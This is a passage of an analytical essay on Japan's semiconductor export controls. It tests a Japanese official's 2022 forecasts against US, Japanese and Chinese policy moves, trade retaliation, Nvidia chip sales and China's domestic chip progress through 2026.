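Kanehara's claim that only the most advanced technology affects security is hard to reconcile with other things he said that day. If military–civil fusion passes civilian technology to the Chinese army, it can pass on ordinary technology too, and one of his examples of technology deciding a war was a cheap drone. Nobody on the panel raised this objection, so any reply has to be inferred from the rules and from Suzuki's arguments.

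Good evidence supports the objection. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems from the war in Ukraine. Only about 80 of those kinds were subject to US export controls, so an army can evidently do a lot of damage with parts that aren't advanced.

The best reply is that controls have to be narrow to be enforceable. The world's factories ship more than a trillion chips a year, and no government can follow them all to their final users. The bureau expected its October rule to produce about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, few enough for officials to read. In slides for the symposium, Suzuki similarly recommends identifying the strategically important technologies, keeping their range as small as possible and leaving the rest to free trade.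 Suzuki also points out that economic pressure has no effect when the target can buy the same general-purpose goods elsewhere. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so Japan would achieve very little by refusing to sell it cheap drone parts.

Military–civil fusion also supports Kanehara's line in one respect, because a limit based on performance, unlike one that blocks only military customers, doesn't depend on knowing who the real customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for a forbidden use, so it required licences even where the supplier could not determine the exact use. However, a performance limit also stops harmless buyers.

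These replies justify a narrow line, but not quite the one Kanehara drew. Enforcement depends on whether China can replace the item, and an advanced product is only the clearest case of one it can't replace. The American rules also cover much less advanced products. A Japanese company that resells an ordinary American pump needs a licence if it knows the pump will help a Chinese factory make 14-nanometre chips. Many suppliers therefore need to ask where their product is going as well as whether it is advanced.

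Companies can also design products around clear limits on chips. Within weeks of the October rules, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. This was legal, and it was the behaviour Kanehara admired in American companies, but it gave China much of the computing power that the controls were supposed to deny it. The United States dropped the data-speed threshold in October 2023, which brought the A800 under the controls.

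Kanehara said he worried most about second- and third-tier suppliers, which had no spare capacity to think about these issues, and he wanted METI and other ministries to help them. Mari Yamamoto, a director of the data-analysis company FRONTEO, confirmed on the panel that all the companies consulting hers were very large. To show what the work involves, she had traced about 20,000 Tesla suppliers from public sources and found a route by which SMIC's products reached Tesla through another Chinese chip company. A parts maker with 50 employees can't do this kind of research. Yajima suggested that small companies go abroad with large Japanese customers they trust. That might give them the information they lack, but they would then rely on the customer's judgement of which business is acceptable.

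## 2023–2026: Japan's chip controls and Kanehara's forecasts

Kanehara's views on technology are much harder to trace after October 2022. No statement of his from 2023 onwards has been found on export controls, AI, military–civil fusion or Rapidus, the state-backed company trying to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. He still comments on security, and the Japan Times' *Japan port call by a nuclear-armed ship would help deter China* (2026) reports his argument that Tokyo should revise its ban on letting nuclear weapons into the country, but this argument concerns deterrence and doesn't indicate his views on chips.

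Events have since tested four of his older forecasts. In 2020 he expected that Washington would not return to its earlier line on China and that Japan would have to choose if the rivalry sharpened. In the October 2022 panel discussion published by ニッセイ基礎研 (2022), he expected that China would make more of its own chips as American controls tightened and that ordinary business in China would continue.

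### The machines on Japan's list

The lawyers Nakagawa and Zhang (2023) explain in *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響* that Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands for limits similar to its own, to make the October 2022 controls more effective. METI published a draft on 31 March 2023, and from 23 July exporters needed a licence for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Eleven deposit thin films on the wafer, four are for lithography (printing the circuit pattern), three etch, three clean, one heats the wafer and one inspects it.

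METI did not name China. It said the change supplemented the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, and took account of other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment. Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so after the invasion of Ukraine its members had little hope of agreeing on such a list. Japan was now acting with a few allies, an approach METI had argued for in 2019. The rules apply to every destination. Exporters can use a bulk licence for 42 friendly countries and territories, but each sale to China needs its own licence.

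Japanese and American rules can differ on whether a sale to the same factory needs a licence. A Japanese company needs one to sell a listed deposition machine to a Chinese factory that makes only older 28-nanometre chips, because Japan's 2023 list covers the machine regardless of what the factory makes. The list does not stop the company from selling an unlisted cleaning machine to a factory making 7-nanometre chips. An American company would need a licence to sell the same sort of machine to that factory, because the US rules also depend on what the customer produces.

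Japan also has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so its controls do not cover machines that other countries make with Japanese technology. They do not bar Japanese citizens from working on foreign equipment in an advanced Chinese factory, as the American rules do for US citizens. METI keeps a list of foreign organisations of concern, but it exists mainly to warn exporters about weapons programmes and is weaker than the US Entity List.

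### Pressure to go further

American toolmakers complained that their Japanese and Dutch rivals could still sell and service machines in China that they could not, and the US government took up their complaint. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that the US wanted Japan to limit exports of chipmaking chemicals such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US had threatened to apply the foreign direct product rule to companies such as Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, if Japan did not tighten its controls. In February 2025, under Donald Trump, the discussion was about whether Japanese engineers should still maintain machines in China.

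This pressure reaches older chips because the machines sold to make them can also make newer ones. The best lithography machines that China can buy print with deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. A factory can make a 28-nanometre chip by printing each layer once, or get the finer lines of a 7-nanometre chip by printing the same layer several times and shifting the pattern slightly each time. The second method is slow and wastes more wafers, but SMIC used it to make the chip for the phone that Huawei released in August 2023.

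In October 2025 the US House of Representatives' select committee on China asked for export controls on all of China instead of particular factories. It found that five leading chip-equipment makers, including Tokyo Electron, had sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, about 39% of their combined sales. Such controls would heavily affect Japanese companies, because most of what they can still legally supply to China is equipment for making older chips.

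Japan has so far tightened its export controls somewhat. Negishi (2025) reported in *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* that the government was adding advanced chips, lithography equipment and the cryocoolers that quantum computers need to its control list. The additions took effect at the end of May 2025. In October METI also widened its "catch-all" rule, under which an exporter may need a licence for an unlisted product if it could help a foreign military with conventional weapons. This brought Japan a little closer to the American practice of controlling exports by their use as well as by product.

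The United States exempted Japan from its direct product rule of December 2024 because Japan's own rules were already comparably strict, according to the Asahi Research Center (2025) in *半導体を巡る米中対立激化、第三国への影響も拡大*. The exemption keeps licensing decisions about most Japanese machines in Tokyo, but Washington can withdraw it, so it is also a constant source of pressure on Japan.

The controls' cost to Japan is less clear. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose after July 2023 and reached almost half in the spring of 2024. Chinese factories were stocking up and building capacity for older chips, and the controls did not cover much of the equipment they wanted. Armstrong, Solís and Urata, in *Economic security and new industrial policy*, call the trade effects of Japan's export controls ambiguous. Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*,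 treat the July 2023 rules as a test of how far allied controls would decouple supply chains. The rise in sales to China suggests that decoupling was not quick, though it can't show what Japan would have sold without the controls.

### China's response

China objected from the start. In April 2023 its foreign minister, Qin Gang, told his Japanese counterpart that the United States had once brutally suppressed Japan's chip industry and was now using the same methods on China. Some in Japan did still resent the earlier dispute. On the 2022 panel Kanehara had complained that Japan's economic ministries lacked military literacy, looked only at the trade disputes with America and were eager for a rematch. METI went ahead with the controls anyway, which suggests that it had changed more than Kanehara's description implied.

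In May 2023 China's commerce ministry accused Japan of abusing export controls. From August China required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to any country. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted sales and servicing. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals it needed for cars. China warned again of damage to trade when Japan announced its 2025 additions to the controls.

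China imposed its heaviest measures on Japan over a separate dispute about Taiwan. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could amount to a threat to Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japan to use force alongside an ally. China then advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen that military. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used in chipmaking. In February it put 20 Japanese companies and institutions under an export ban and another 20, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list that subjects them to stricter licensing.

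Kanehara had warned of this in the October 2022 keynote, where he said that China squeezes exports to Japan when something happens. His example was 2010, when Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler that had rammed coast guard vessels. China detained employees of the Japanese builder Fujita and, on Kanehara's account, stopped all rare earth exports to Japan. The export stop is less certain than he made it sound, since Amy King and Shiro Armstrong argued in 2013 that Japanese import figures do not clearly show one. The 2026 measures are much better evidence for his warning because Beijing announced them and named Japan as the target.

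He also explained why Japan would find it hard to prepare. When Germany and others planned refineries for rare minerals in places such as Kazakhstan, he said, China raised its output, the price collapsed and the new plants failed. No private company will build a refinery under those conditions, so a government has to guarantee a price or pay for stockpiles. Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths after 2010, but Armstrong and colleagues find that it has made little progress in reducing its dependence on China for critical products in general.

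The forecast that Japan would have to choose therefore came partly true. Japan joined the American chip controls within a year of being asked, and both the United States and China have put pressure on it since. But it has chosen product by product, rather than making a single choice between two blocs, and has tried to keep the rest of its trade with China. Refusing the Americans over chips might not have spared Japan from Chinese punishment, because the worst of it was for what Japan's prime minister said about Taiwan.

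Chinese rules can also constrain Japanese companies without any action by the Japanese government. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and, as the Asahi Research Center notes, applied the ban to re-exports through third countries such as Japan. A Japanese trader that bought Chinese gallium and sold it to an American customer would have broken Chinese law while complying with Japanese law. In November 2025 China suspended the ban for a year. *Japan's Economic Security and Strategic Technology Policy*, an interview with the METI official Kazumi Nishikawa, includes access to key materials and the race for AI among the pressures on Japanese industry.

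### American policy since 2025

Kanehara's forecast about Joe Biden was right. METI's *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries* records that the Biden administration kept or tightened the tariffs, export controls and other measures it inherited from Trump. Trump unexpectedly loosened some of the controls in his second term.

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay within US export limits, but by August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in October, the US suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended its newest controls on rare earths. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, with the government taking 25%.

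The Commerce Department put this into a rule in January 2026. It would now judge applications case by case for chips that had a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the October 2022 threshold, and met a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States before sending them to China, and they could ship no more than half as many as they sold to American customers. Chinese officials were not keen on the purchases and had already discouraged companies from using the H20, partly to protect demand for Chinese chips.

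By late 2026 policy was tightening again in some areas. Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing time over the internet from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies. On 3 December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, and lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval to proceed, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

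The United States still restricts the trade by taking a share of each sale and capping the number of chips, so it has not returned to its policy before 2018, when it hoped that trade would make China more like itself. Kanehara's forecast holds up if it means that the old trust would not come back. But what he implied in 2022 was closer to a prediction that controls would only tighten, which has held up badly.

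Kanehara's reasoning also missed the leverage that rare earths gave China over the United States. In 2019 he had explained the conflict by the trade deficit and China's need to keep its factories at home, which implied that Washington had the stronger position. But the 2025 truce owed a good deal to China's control of rare earths, a means of pressure he knew well but had discussed as a danger to Japan. The result is awkward for Japan, which has accepted Chinese anger over its export controls on advanced chipmaking machines while the United States sells China some advanced chips.

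### China's own chips

China's effort to make its own chips was well under way by 2022, so predicting it took little foresight. Its progress since then matters more. SMIC's 7-nanometre chip of 2023 came sooner than many American officials had expected. At the end of 2025 Reuters reported that China was requiring at least half the equipment in chipmakers' new production lines to be Chinese. Japanese toolmakers may eventually lose more sales to this requirement than to METI's list.

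Memory chips are probably China's clearest success. In *DRAMとNANDの「二刀流」目指す？*, 大原 (2026) describes how CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, have raised large sums by selling shares during the AI boom. Each is reportedly considering a move into the other's market. YMTC has evidently kept growing despite being on the Entity List since December 2022.

Huawei's plans are harder to judge. In *ファーウェイ開発の半導体が｢世界最先端｣に躍り出る？*, Caixin's editors (2026) report that it aims by 2031 to match the performance of a 1.4-nanometre chip. Its method, "logic folding", is meant to carry signals across the chip more efficiently and so rely less on shrinking the transistors. Whether Huawei meets the target will therefore depend heavily on how performance is compared, and TSMC plans to make actual 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028. China also lacks a working replacement for the extreme-ultraviolet lithography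 machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

The best evidence that Chinese chips are still not enough comes from the companies that need them. Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Kanehara was right about the direction, and China has moved faster in memory and older chips than in the processors used to train AI.

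It is unclear whether the controls caused this. They gave Chinese factories a reason to buy Chinese machines that were worse than the imported ones, and those orders paid for improvements. But the controls also kept out the machines that would have let China catch up fastest. The evidence so far does not show which effect is larger.

### Ordinary business in China

Kanehara's last forecast held in that Japanese companies are still in China and China is still Japan's largest trading partner. But cars were his example of a safe business, and Japanese carmakers have done badly there. Their share of the Chinese passenger car market fell from about 23% in 2020 to about 11% in 2024, and Mitsubishi Motors stopped making cars in China in 2023. The cause was competition from Chinese electric cars, not export controls. China's economy grew, as Kanehara had assumed, but local brands got the benefit.

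The Chinese measures of 2026 are a harder test of Kanehara's rule that only the most advanced technology affects security, because China's ban depends on who the buyer is and what the goods are for. Subaru sells family cars and also builds helicopters for Japan's Self-Defense Forces, so its suppliers in China may have to show that even an ordinary material will go into the cars. Kanehara's advice to separate the China business from the American one does not help, because the Japanese parent company itself does both civilian and defence work. It would have to separate its defence work from the rest of its business, yet he wanted more Japanese companies to do defence research.

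Some ordinary-looking business with China now involves the most advanced chips. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese internet company Tencent was using Nvidia's newest processors in a data centre near Osaka, through a Japanese company called Datasection. No chip went to China, and the Japanese side was renting out computing time, as cloud companies routinely do. Under the American rule of November 2026, an arrangement of that size would probably need a licence. A company that checked only its shipments to China would have missed the problem, but applying Kanehara's test would rightly raise concern because the chips are as advanced as any on sale.
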